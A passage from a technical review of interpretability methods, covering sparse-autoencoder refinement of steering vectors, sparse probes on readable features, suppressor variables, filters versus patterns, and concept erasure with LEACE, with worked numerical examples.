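|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 38 | 46 | 24 | 12 |
| Refusal | 34 | 32 | 32 | 34 |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 26 | 16 | 20 |
| Survival instinct | 14 | 22 | 10 | 16 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 2 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| Corrigibility | 14 | 18 | 14 | 12 |

Cleaning seems to improve the mean-difference vectors, but the evidence is weak. Each test had 50 questions, so one answer changes the score by 2 points, and picking the best of four settings favours the cleaned vectors. For example, the four settings for the survival-instinct probe gave 4, 2, 16 and 2, and the table lists the 16. The gains are more convincing for the mean-difference vectors for sycophancy, survival instinct and immediate rewards, because all four settings beat the original.

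Zhao and colleagues tested whether the removed latents were noise by putting them back and amplifying them by up to 12 times. This generally made steering worse. The result shows that the latents can harm steering when amplified, but not that they do so at their normal strength.

*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) also adds features related in meaning to the target, to compensate for having few training examples. The coefficients then describe an edited vector, which may include features that were not in the original.

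### Domains and personality traits

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* handles negative coefficients another way, by learning the dictionary from steering vectors. Each training vector is the difference between an activation from a positive example and the most similar activation from a negative one. The sparse autoencoder has only 16 latents. Their coefficients cannot be negative, but the autoencoder can learn a separate direction for a decrease. Training the encoder on differences also avoids the mismatch that Mayne and colleagues found.

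One test used answers to medical research questions as positive examples and answers to general instructions as negative ones. In a middle-to-late layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, the medical vector had four clearly distinct parts:

- cell signalling and gene regulation
- medical treatments and procedures
- research studies and findings
- diseases and their complications

GPT-5.4 labelled each direction by describing how the model's answers changed when the direction was added. These labels therefore describe a direction's effect, whereas the usual labels describe the text that activates a latent. Other models then discarded directions that were irrelevant, redundant or poorly described, so the four parts are not a complete account of the vector.

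The researchers measured how consistent each direction was by steering answers to 128 unrelated instructions, describing the main change in each answer, and comparing the descriptions. The descriptions' average similarity was 0.33 for the four parts and 0.21 for the whole vector. The parts were more consistent on average in seven of the eight combinations of model, layer and dataset. In the eighth, the whole vector was almost entirely about cyberattacks. A simpler method, singular value decomposition, also found sensible medical directions, but some of its other directions for the medical data were about climate change and neural networks.

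Work on personality also identifies features that become less active when a trait is present. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) encodes positive and negative examples of each trait with a sparse autoencoder for layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It then ranks the latents that promote the trait and those that suppress it in two separate lists. These lists decompose the trait in the sense of δ, although the method uses them to choose latents for steering and does not start from a finished trait vector.

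*DeSRPA* (2026), a system for spoken role-play, skips the decomposition by learning the coefficients directly. It trains vectors for 30 facets of personality, each of them a list u of changes to the latents z. Training moves z + u towards the average latents of examples with the trait (μ⁺) and away from those of examples without it (μ⁻), by minimising

‖z + u − μ⁺‖² − ‖z + u − μ⁻‖² + λ(|u₁| + |u₂| + …)

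plus a term that preserves the quality of the model's text. Expanding the squares cancels every term in u². What remains for each latent, apart from a constant, is

−2(μᵢ⁺ − μᵢ⁻)uᵢ + λ|uᵢ|

The difference in brackets is the coefficient δᵢ obtained by encoding before subtracting. If its size is below λ/2, the best value of uᵢ is zero. If it is above λ/2, the expression keeps falling as uᵢ grows, and only the text-quality term limits that growth. Which latents are selected, and with what signs, therefore mostly reflects how the two sets of examples differ. The size of each uᵢ depends on how far that latent can change before the model's writing suffers, so a large uᵢ need not mark a feature central to the trait.

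## Training a classifier on readable features and reading its weights

Researchers who want a readable probe have two options. They can train the probe on raw activations and then calculate its response to each readable feature. Or they can convert every activation into a list of feature values and train the probe on those. Its score is then

s = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₙzₙ + b

where zᵢ is the value of feature i, and each weight βᵢ already belongs to a named feature.

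The two approaches can give different feature weights. If activations are exact sums of features, a raw probe with weight vector w gives feature i a weight of w·fᵢ, so every raw probe is equivalent to a classifier on feature values. But when the dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions, some classifiers on feature values are not equivalent to any raw probe. For example, a probe on a 4,096-dimensional activation has only 4,096 weights, and these determine the weight it gives each of the 65,536 features in a large dictionary. A classifier on the feature values can set each of those 65,536 weights separately, so it can set nearly all of them to zero and leave a list short enough to read.

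### Reading a finished probe for blonde hair

In *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) interpreted a probe they had already trained on CLIP's vectors for the CelebA photographs to detect blonde hair. Their dictionary was the 8,192 decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder for CLIP, and they named each direction after the closest entry in SpLiCE's vocabulary. They took the dot product of the probe with each direction, which gives the probe's response to one unit of that feature, and listed the seven directions with the highest dot products.

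Kaushik and colleagues did this with two dictionaries. For an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the list included "beautiful blonde" and "bleach", but also "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". For an autoencoder trained to encourage an image and its caption to activate the same latents, the list included "blond girl", "blonde woman", "young blonde" and "britney spears". The probe was the same both times, and they attribute the difference to the latents' names. Many latents in an ordinary autoencoder respond only to images or only to text, so the word closest to an image latent may have little to do with what activates it.

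They take "girl" and "woman" as a hint that the probe also relies on gender, since blonde hair and gender are correlated in CelebA. The list alone is weak evidence for this, because both names also mention blond hair, and a probe that detected only hair colour would still respond strongly to a latent for blonde women. Comparing the probe's responses to blond men and dark-haired women would distinguish the two explanations.

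"Golden retriever" is in both lists, although this latent probably never fires on celebrity portraits and so contributes nothing to their scores. Multiplying each response by the latent's average strength on the photographs would better show what the probe uses in practice.

### Training on the feature values

A hobbyist published a worked example of the other approach, using Gemma 2 2B and a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 latents. The data were 64 sentence pairs contrasting AI and computing with human or traditional activities. One pair is "Neural networks learn patterns from data" and "Students learn patterns from textbooks".

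The hobbyist recorded the latents at the last token of each sentence and kept the 2,000 whose averages differed most between the two groups, relative to the variation within each group. A sparse linear model then gave weights to 82 of them, 48 positive and 34 negative. It classified 88.5% of the held-out sentences correctly. These are some of the weights, ranked by size:

| Rank | Label of the latent | Weight |
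|---|---|---|
| 1 | innovation and technology development | +0.0474 |
| 5 | names or terms related to "Blas" and "laser" | −0.0213 |
| 8 | fortune cookies and superstitions | −0.0155 |
| 10 | laws and legal concepts | +0.0144 |
| 11 | technical processes and methodologies | −0.0138 |
| 12 | artificial intelligence and its applications | +0.0129 |
| 19 | trains and railways | +0.0087 |

The accuracy suggests that the latents carry information that distinguishes the two groups, but the figure is imprecise. The reported accuracy, precision and recall all match 23 correct answers out of 26, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 96% for the accuracy. The model also classified every training sentence correctly, but this is weak evidence because a linear model with 2,000 inputs can usually separate about 100 sentences however they are labelled.

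The top weight shows only that, for sentences like these and with the other latents held constant, more activity in the "innovation" latent raises the score. It doesn't show that Gemma represents AI mainly as innovation, because the positive sentences also cover processors, operating systems and semiconductors. A latent for technology in general can help classify nearly all of them, while a latent for AI helps only with those about AI. If the pairs had contrasted neural networks with databases, "innovation" would probably have received much less weight and "artificial intelligence" more.

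The classifier also splits weight between the AI latent and related latents for language-processing code (+0.0213), loading and saving models (+0.0194), loss functions (+0.0112) and machine learning (+0.0040). Together with the AI latent's weight, these add up to +0.0688, more than the weight on "innovation". This total is only a rough guide, since the latents may fire at different strengths.

The fortune-cookie weight is harder to explain. The hobbyist wondered whether the probe or the latent's label was wrong. The probe had only about 100 training sentences, so the latent firing by chance on one or two of them could explain the weight. A latent can also get a weight because it cancels noise in other latents.

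The hobbyist summarised the result as technology and code minus emotions and superstitions. This summary is selective. The largest negative weight in the table belongs to the "Blas" and "laser" latent, which has no obvious connection to emotions or superstitions. The "technical processes" latent also has a negative weight, while the latents for laws and railways have positive ones.

The hobbyist then built a steering vector by multiplying each latent's decoder direction by its weight and summing the results. Applying it with a strength of −2,000 made Gemma call itself "a woman of the sea, a woman of the moon", though it still answered that it was an AI when asked directly. As with other probes, there is reason to doubt that weights chosen to detect a concept will work well for steering. The test also had no control, such as a random vector of the same length, so it can't show that the emotion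 and superstition latents produced these answers.

### Near-duplicate features

Feature splitting, in which similar latents share one concept, makes the weights of a sparse classifier unstable. Suppose two latents always have the same value, and the best total weight on that value is 0.04. The lasso's penalty, λ(|β₁| + |β₂|), is 0.04λ whether the weights are 0.04 and 0, 0 and 0.04, or 0.02 and 0.02. The predictions are also identical, so the lasso's objective is the same for all three solutions.

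Real near-duplicate latents differ slightly, and the lasso tends to give most of the weight to the one that fits the training examples a little better, often leaving the other at zero. Replacing a few training sentences can switch which latent gets the weight while hardly changing the accuracy. If one latent is labeled "machine learning" and the other "data analysis", the switch gives the reader a different account of the concept.

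The *elastic net* adds a penalty on the squares of the weights. It minimises

½‖y − Zβ‖² + λ₁(|β₁| + … + |βₙ|) + ½λ₂(β₁² + … + βₙ²)

where y lists the correct answers and Z holds the feature values for each example. The squares of 0.04 and 0 add up to 0.0016, while those of 0.02 and 0.02 add up to only 0.0008, so the elastic net divides the weight equally between identical latents. For latents that are merely similar, setting the derivatives to zero gives

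β₁ − β₂ = (z₁ − z₂)·e / λ₂

as long as both weights are non-zero and have the same sign. Here z₁ and z₂ list the two latents' values over the training examples, and e lists the model's errors. The more alike the latents are, the closer their weights.

The drawback is a longer list with smaller weights. If ten similar latents represent the same concept, each gets about a tenth of the weight, and the concept can look less important than a concept represented by one latent. To compare concepts fairly, a reader has to group similar latents and add up their weights, as with the AI latents above.

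The hobbyist used an elastic net but set the balance between its two penalties by cross-validation, which resulted in a pure lasso. Cross-validation optimizes accuracy on held-out examples, and that accuracy hardly depends on which of two near-duplicate latents gets the weight. Refitting the model on many random subsets of the sentences and counting how often each latent gets a nonzero weight tests stability more directly.

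Taking the dot product of a finished probe with each feature avoids this instability, because the result for one feature doesn't depend on what else the dictionary contains. Near-duplicates then all appear in the list. For example, in Kaushik and colleagues' analysis, the better dictionary had two latents named "beautiful blonde" among its top seven.

### Leakage

A stable weight can still mislead if the feature's value contains more information than its name suggests. This problem is well known in *concept bottleneck models*, which score a set of named concepts and then predict the answer from those scores alone. A model for identifying birds might score "white wings" and "forked tail", then use a linear layer to choose the species. The layer's weights seem to explain the choice.

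However, if developers train both stages together, training favours any score that helps to identify the species. The model might give terns 0.9 for "white wings" and gulls 0.7, even though their wings are equally white. Both scores correctly indicate white wings, but the linear layer can use the difference to tell the birds apart. A reader who sees a large weight on "white wings" would wrongly conclude that wing colour distinguishes terns from gulls.

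This is *leakage*. A score s leaks information about the answer y if it helps to predict y even among examples for which the true value of the concept, c, is the same:

P(y | s, c) ≠ P(y | c)

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the information in the decimals, although the pattern of wrong scores can still reveal information about the species. Developers can also train the concept scores separately, using only concept labels. Training then does not push the scores to encode the species, but they can still reflect whatever tends to accompany a concept in the training images.

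Researchers name latents only after training, so a name can leave out part of what a latent responds to. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, tested for this in a network that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in the Antarctic ice. One latent seemed to detect "clean" events, which contain few of the signals most prone to noise. Among clean events alone, the latent still separated bright ones from dim ones with an AUC of 0.821. (The AUC here is the probability that a random bright event scores higher than a random dim one, so guessing gives 0.5.) They renamed it a "bright-clean" latent. If they had kept the name "clean", a classifier that relied on brightness would have seemed to rely on signal quality.

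### Accuracy compared with ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether restricting a classifier to a few readable features makes it more reliable by giving it fewer accidental patterns to learn from. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the yes and no examples and trained a classifier on them with a lasso penalty. They compared it with five kinds of classifier trained on raw activations, including an ordinary linear probe.

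Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a practitioner would get better results with latent-based classifiers among the options. For each task, their imagined practitioner tries several methods, chooses the one that does best on validation data, and then measures its AUC on separate test data. Picking the best test result after the fact would favour whichever approach had more attempts.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner would have chosen a latent-based classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Adding latents still brought no meaningful improvement when the researchers made the tasks harder by using as few as two examples or making one group as rare as 5%. When training labels were wrong, the validation data were also unreliable, so the researchers compared one latent-based classifier directly with a linear probe and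 again found no advantage.

The latents also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then in French translations. A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", didn't show this limit. The researchers also had a language model rank the latents by relevance, to drop the irrelevant ones. On two tasks, going from eight latents to one raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than it had fallen when the data changed.

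An earlier study by researchers at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for latents. It used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched to the highest value, latents beat a last-token probe on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. But the comparison was unfair because only the latent values came from the whole text. After they added a raw-activation probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes several such cases, in which early gains for sparse autoencoders disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough alternative.

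In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a task with more practical importance. The task was to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including those disguised by *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different datasets, with different jailbreaks. A linear probe on raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 in training and over 0.999 on the new data.

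No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents could, and they were nearly perfect on held-out prompts of the same kind but distinctly worse on the new kinds of prompt. Training the sparse autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had lost information. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the original autoencoder's reconstructions, performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on the new ones.

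Smith and colleagues considered several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have missed the concepts that matter. Accidental patterns in the training data may also have latents, in which case a classifier that uses only a few latents is no less likely to rely on those patterns than a full probe. The team could not tell which explanation was right, but the results contributed to its decision to deprioritize work on sparse autoencoders.

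The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that these experiments don't test how well a sparse autoencoder decomposes activations. He argued that even with a perfect set of readable latents, a classifier limited to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. A member of the DeepMind team replied that such a large gap between the classifier and the probe still implied that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts. Another commenter suggested that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the one in the labels. A latent that matched the model's concept exactly would then perform worse than a probe trained on the labels, even though it would represent the model's concept more accurately.

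Marks's objection is persuasive about the meaning of individual latents, but the accuracy gap matters more when interpreting the classifier's weights. If a probe on the raw activations is much more accurate than a classifier on 20 latents, the activations contain information about the concept that those 20 weights leave out.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues measured how much a short list leaves out. They predicted properties of neutrino events from the network's 256-number summary of each event, from all 1,024 latents of a sparse autoencoder, and from smaller selections of latents. The first three columns of numbers show the share of the variation that each model explained:

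| Property | Raw activations | All latents | Best single latent | Latents needed for 90% of the all-latents score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 |
| Vertical spread | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 |
| Straightness | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 |
| Concentration of light | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 |

For three of the four properties, the latents together contained as much usable information as the raw activations. But that information was spread over dozens or hundreds of latents, so a short list would have described only a small part of it. The last column gives upper limits, because the selection method added latents one at a time and may have missed smaller sets that work as well.

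### Finding mistakes in the data

Readable weights were more useful for finding problems in the training data. In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, and removing them probably helped the raw probe too.

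Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One latent distinguished them with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The researchers also found the flaw with an ordinary probe, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. A sparse autoencoder with labelled latents makes this check quicker.

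The labels can also hide a sensible result. In a task of recognising places in Italy, the best latent had an AUC of 0.989, so it evidently responded to Italian things, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reader who trusted the label would have wrongly suspected an accidental pattern.

One latent responded to ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences that linguists have marked as acceptable or not. The majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the latent matched the majority vote more often than a classifier on 128 latents did, and much more often than an ordinary probe did. This is probably because the probe had learned to reproduce mistakes in its training labels, while a single latent has little capacity to fit those mistakes. Over all sentences, the three were about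 equally accurate.

### Piece values in chess

Nobody knows the correct weights for most concepts, but chess is an exception. Players have long counted a knight or a bishop as worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself, has a network that estimates the expected result from any position. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) fits a model that predicts this estimate from the number of pieces of each kind. This reverses the usual direction of a probe, since the named features predict the network's output.

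They repeated the fit for versions of the network saved during a million steps of training. The weights gradually approached the accepted piece values. This is good evidence that the weights describe the network, because a method that always returned the accepted values would have done so from the start.

In an earlier paper, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), DeepMind estimated piece values from the results of AlphaZero's games rather than from its network's evaluations. It valued a knight at 3.05 pawns, a bishop at 3.33, a rook at 5.63 and a queen at 9.5. Because these values measure how much each piece helped AlphaZero win, they are an independent check on the values people use, but they don't show how its network evaluates a position.

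Piece counts avoid several of the problems with latents. A knight count measures only the number of knights. There are only a few kinds of piece, none of them near-duplicates, and positions are plentiful. But the fitted weights still depend on which features the model leaves out. A queen usually gives a player more possible moves, so part of the queen's weight may reflect mobility if the model has no feature for it.

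McGrath and colleagues also fitted the network's estimates using broader concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Material was the main predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only much later. In a model with only piece counts, the weights of pieces that tend to accompany king safety and mobility include some of the influence of those concepts. Adding mobility to the model could therefore change the queen's weight without any change in AlphaZero.

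## Why a large weight can fall on a feature unrelated to the concept

Training fits all of a classifier's weights together, so each feature's weight depends on the other features, as with AlphaZero's queen and mobility. A feature with no information about the concept can therefore get a large weight, even when every feature has an accurate name, data is plentiful and the classifier is the best one possible. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained this problem to brain researchers, who often read a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain performs a task, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*.

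### Subtracting a heartbeat

Suppose two electrodes record a person's brain. Electrode 1 picks up a signal s that differs between two mental tasks, along with interference d from the heartbeat. Electrode 2 picks up only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

If the heartbeat is much stronger than the signal, a classifier that uses electrode 1 alone will perform poorly. But x₁ − x₂ = s recovers the signal exactly, so the best linear classifier has weights of 1 and −1. Someone who assumed that a large weight means an electrode records the signal would wrongly conclude that both electrodes do.

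Statisticians call x₂ a *suppressor variable*. It contains no information about the target, but it gets a weight because it cancels noise in another feature. A measurement from an earlier time can do the same. For example, a classifier that detects the brain's response to a picture may compare activity before and after the picture appears. The earlier activity then gets a large weight, although it can't contain a response to the picture.

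Readable features in a language model can be suppressors too. Suppose a "positive words" feature is stronger in favourable reviews but also in long ones, because long reviews contain more words of every kind. Suppose also that a "text length" feature is equally strong, on average, in favourable and unfavourable reviews. A classifier for favourable reviews will give "text length" a negative weight to correct "positive words" for length, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model associates long reviews with dissatisfaction.

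### A suppressor with twice the weight

A suppressor's weight can also be positive, and larger than that of the informative feature. In a numerical example from Haufe and colleagues, two groups have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). Within each group, the measurements are normally distributed with the covariance matrix

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

so x₁ has a variance of 1.02, x₂ has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. When x₁ is above its group's mean, x₂ tends to be below. The second feature has the same distribution in both groups, so a classifier that used it alone could only guess.

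Now consider the score x₁ + k·x₂. Its group means are 1.5 and −1.5 whatever k is, because x₂ averages zero in both groups. The best k is therefore the one that makes the score vary least within each group. That variance is

1.02 − 0.60k + 0.15k²

which is lowest at k = 2, where it falls from 1.02 to 0.42. The best weights are (1, 2), so the uninformative feature gets twice the weight of the informative one. It earns this weight: x₁ alone misclassifies about 7% of cases, and x₁ + 2x₂ misclassifies about 1%.

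With any number of features, if both groups have the same covariance matrix, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the mean difference. Here Δμ = (3, 0), and

Σ⁻¹Δμ = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / 0.063 = (7.14, 14.29)

which is again proportional to (1, 2).

### The covariance correction

To find out which features contain the signal, Haufe and colleagues reverse the question and ask how much each feature changes when the classifier's score changes. Write each feature as

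xᵢ = pᵢs + εᵢ

where s = w·x is now the score and εᵢ is the part of the feature that is uncorrelated with it. Taking the covariance of both sides with s gives Cov(xᵢ, s) = pᵢ·Var(s). Since s is itself a weighted sum of the features, the full list of covariances is the features' covariance matrix times w. Therefore

p = Σw / Var(s)

The weights w are the filter that extracts the signal, and p is the pattern along which the signal moves the data. In the numerical example,

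Σw = (1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (0.42, 0)

which is proportional to (1, 0) and names the right feature. Strictly, the covariance should be taken over both groups together. This changes the 1.02 to 3.27 and the result to (2.67, 0), which has the same direction.

The correction works because multiplying Σ⁻¹Δμ by Σ leaves Δμ. This classifier's pattern is therefore the difference between the class means, Δμ, which a researcher could have computed without training a classifier. The match is exact for classifiers fitted by least squares. For others, such as those with a penalty on the weights, the pattern describes what the classifier extracts, including any noise it failed to remove. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking a classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

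We can score every example and compute the covariance of each latent with the score. This avoids computing the full covariance matrix, so a large dictionary is not a problem.

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated recordings from a grid of 64 sensors. They placed the signal in the upper-left and lower-left corners and stronger interference in the upper-left and upper-right corners. The classifiers' weights correlated with the true map of the signal at only 0.44 to 0.76, while the patterns correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99. All the classifiers put large weights on the upper-right corner, where there was no signal. These weights hardly changed between simulations, so refitting on new data would not have exposed the suppressors, although it does expose unstable weights among near-duplicate features. Penalising the weights to get a shorter list didn't remove the suppressors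 either.

The electric field of a single source in the brain has a predictable shape on the scalp, which allowed a check on real data. For five components of a resting person's brain waves, single-source fields had correlations of at least 0.96 with the patterns, but only between 0.27 and 0.56 with the corresponding filters.

### Filters and patterns in neural networks

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) applied this distinction to artificial networks. It points out that interference largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights, because the weights have to be orthogonal to the interference to ignore it. Probes and the class vectors of an image classifier are filters, while mean differences are patterns. In a sparse autoencoder, each latent's encoder direction is a filter and its decoder direction is a pattern, as Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shaping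 & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. In the earlier example with dogs and wolves, the encoder row (1, −4/3) detected dogs by tilting away from the wolf direction.

The distinction carries over to decompositions. A probe's response to a feature, w·fᵢ, can be large for a suppressor. If activations are sums of features, the probe's pattern is

Cov(a, s) = Cov(z₁, s)·f₁ + Cov(z₂, s)·f₂ + …

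so each coefficient in the pattern measures how much a feature's strength varies with the probe's score. A suppressor that is unrelated to the score gets a coefficient of zero.

According to Fel and colleagues, filters and patterns coincide only when activations vary equally in all directions. This condition is needed for them to coincide for every concept, but for a single concept the covariance matrix only has to stretch or shrink the pattern without changing its direction. In the numerical example, x₂ would get no weight if it were uncorrelated with x₁ within each group. Real activations rarely meet even this weaker condition exactly, which is why the best direction for detecting a concept almost always differed from the best direction for steering in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

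The filter is better for detecting a concept. The pattern is the natural choice for steering, because adding the filter (1, 2) would change x₂ twice as much as x₁, although the concept never changes x₂. For interpretation, the choice depends on the question, because the pattern shows which features change with the concept and the filter shows which features the classifier responds to.

### Tests on image classifiers

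In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared filters and patterns in image classifiers where they could measure a concept's true direction. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and generated artificial birds with interchangeable parts, then recorded how the activations changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the patterns were closer to the true direction, but the filters more accurately separated images with the concept from images without it. The result for patterns is unsurprising because the true direction was also a difference between activations with and without the concept.

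In a further test of how the vectors work in use, each species of artificial bird had a single defining part, and all its other parts were random, so a good classifier had to rely on the defining part. Pahde and colleagues measured how often moving an activation along the concept vector raised the score of the right species. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, patterns got the highest possible sensitivity scores, while filters understated the sensitivity and even gave it the wrong sign for some birds defined by their wings. In ResNet18, both kinds of vector got perfect scores.

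In the other test, Pahde and colleagues tried to stop classifiers from using shortcuts, such as treating a timestamp as a sign of melanoma. They retrained the classifiers with a penalty on how much the output changed along the concept vector. Before retraining, a heatmap method attributed 62% of the evidence for VGG16's predictions to the timestamp. Retraining with the pattern reduced this share to 26%, while retraining with the best filter reduced it only to 54%. For band-aids, which appear in some of the original photographs, the share fell from 51% to 31% with the pattern and to 43% with the best filter.

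The pattern did not always give better results. In ResNet18, it raised accuracy on photographs with added timestamps from 54% to 73%, compared with 60% for the best filter, but accuracy on clean photographs fell from 84% to 76%. On the brightened X-rays, accuracy was 67% with the pattern and 74% with the best filter. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may have been correlated with brightness, in which case the pattern would have included them and the penalty would have suppressed them too.

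Fel and colleagues explain why such a penalty needs the pattern. If a concept moves activations along the pattern v, a linear classifier with weights u ignores the concept only when u·v = 0. Weights at right angles to the filter don't always meet this condition. In the numerical example, the weights (2, −1) are at right angles to the filter (1, 2), but their dot product with the pattern (1, 0) is 2.

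They tested a whole series of directions between and beyond the two, using pictures of birds in which every training example of a water bird had a water background and every land bird a land background. Each direction maximises

(squared correlation with the background) × (variance along the direction)^γ

At γ = 0, this gives the filter. At γ = 1, the variance cancels out and leaves the squared gap between the group means, which is largest along the mean difference. Large values of γ lead towards the direction in which the activations vary most, whether or not the concept causes that variation.

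Fel and colleagues penalised reliance on each direction in turn and measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. Accuracy was only 61% to 63% with the filter. It rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and then fell. One type of classifier did about 1.5 points better at γ = 1.5 than with the mean difference. Many directions near the mean difference therefore work about equally well, so a good result with one of them does not show that it is the concept's exact direction.

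### Erasing a concept

Some researchers want to remove a concept from a network's activations, for example to stop a model from using a job applicant's gender. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor of the concept can do better than one that ignores the activations exactly when the groups with and without the concept have the same mean activation. Erasure therefore has to remove the difference between the means, which is the pattern.

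Removing the filter does not fully erase the concept. In the numerical example, projecting out the filter direction (1, 2) leaves a mean difference of (2.4, −1.2), and a new classifier trained on what remains is still about 90% accurate. Projecting out the pattern instead sets x₁ to zero, which erases the concept but also removes everything else that x₁ contained.

The LEACE method combines the two vectors. It subtracts the pattern from each activation, in the amount that the filter detects:

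a′ = a − p · [w·(a − μ)] / (w·p)

where μ is the average activation. In the example, w·p = 1, so

x′ = (x₁, x₂) − (x₁ + 2x₂) · (1, 0) = (−2x₂, x₂)

The new first entry, −2x₂, is the best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂, so LEACE keeps the part of x₁ that can be predicted from x₂ and removes the rest. The average squared change is 2.67, compared with 3.27 for setting x₁ to zero. *LEACE* proves that no other affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) equalises the means with a smaller average squared change.

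When researchers erase a concept from a generative model, they often just project out the mean difference. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) proves that this is a special case of LEACE, for activations with zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations.

Equal means do not remove all information about the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank the two groups. Suppose every score in one group is 0, while 90% of the scores in the other are 1 and the rest are −9. Both averages are 0, but a random member of the second group outscores a member of the first 90% of the time.

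Nonlinear methods can recover even more. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE to the ninth layer of an image network while training it. At that layer, a new linear probe for the background then had an AUC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two more layers, linear probes could detect the background again. LEACE had made the group means equal, but the activations still varied around those means differently in each group, and the later layers turned this difference into one that linear probes could detect.

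### How common suppressors are

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the examples from Haufe and colleagues are special cases in which the signal is weak compared with the noise. They divided recordings from 38 electrodes on the brain of a resting epilepsy patient into short trials and randomly labelled each trial A or B. They added an artificial signal to some electrodes in the A trials, varying its strength and the number of electrodes. This kept the real noise, and they knew which electrodes had no signal.

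They trained a support vector machine and a second classifier that favours using few electrodes. Electrodes without the added signal got high weights only when that signal was weak, and even then seldom ranked among the top ten. Comparing the two conditions one electrode at a time is not a perfect reference either, because it produced false alarms when the signal was strong. The weights matched the added signal better when averaged within each electrode (a similarity of 0.84 for the support vector machine) than at individual moments (0.66). Adding up the weights of related latents may help in the same way.

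The reassurance depends partly on the classifier. A support vector machine finds the widest gap between the nearest examples of two groups. When the groups are far apart, the line joining those examples is almost parallel to the mean difference, so the weights approach the pattern. Weights computed as Σ⁻¹Δμ don't approach the pattern as the groups move apart. In the numerical example, doubling the distance between the means leaves the direction of the weights at (1, 2).

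Correlations between electrodes also matter, because without them there is no shared noise to cancel. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda used one patient's recordings and did not vary these correlations. They also acknowledge that researchers can't easily tell how strong the signal is in their own data. In a dictionary of latents, suppressors are presumably most common among latents that often fire together.

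A different reply is that a suppressor's weight correctly describes the classifier. In the review example, adding neutral sentences to a review without changing its positive words lowers the score. Someone who wants to predict the classifier's mistakes, or to fool it, needs to know this, and the pattern would not show it. Haufe and colleagues agree that such weights are not errors, since the classifier needs them to remove noise. It would still be a mistake to conclude from the weight on length that the concept itself involves length.

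### How patterns mislead

Patterns have the opposite weakness: they include anything that is correlated with the concept in the examples. Suppose that 80% of the favourable reviews are about hotels and 80% of the unfavourable ones are about films. Positive words minus length still identifies the favourable reviews perfectly, so the classifier doesn't need to know the subject. If the "hotels" feature is 1 for a hotel review and 0 otherwise, its average is 0.8 in one group and 0.2 in the other:

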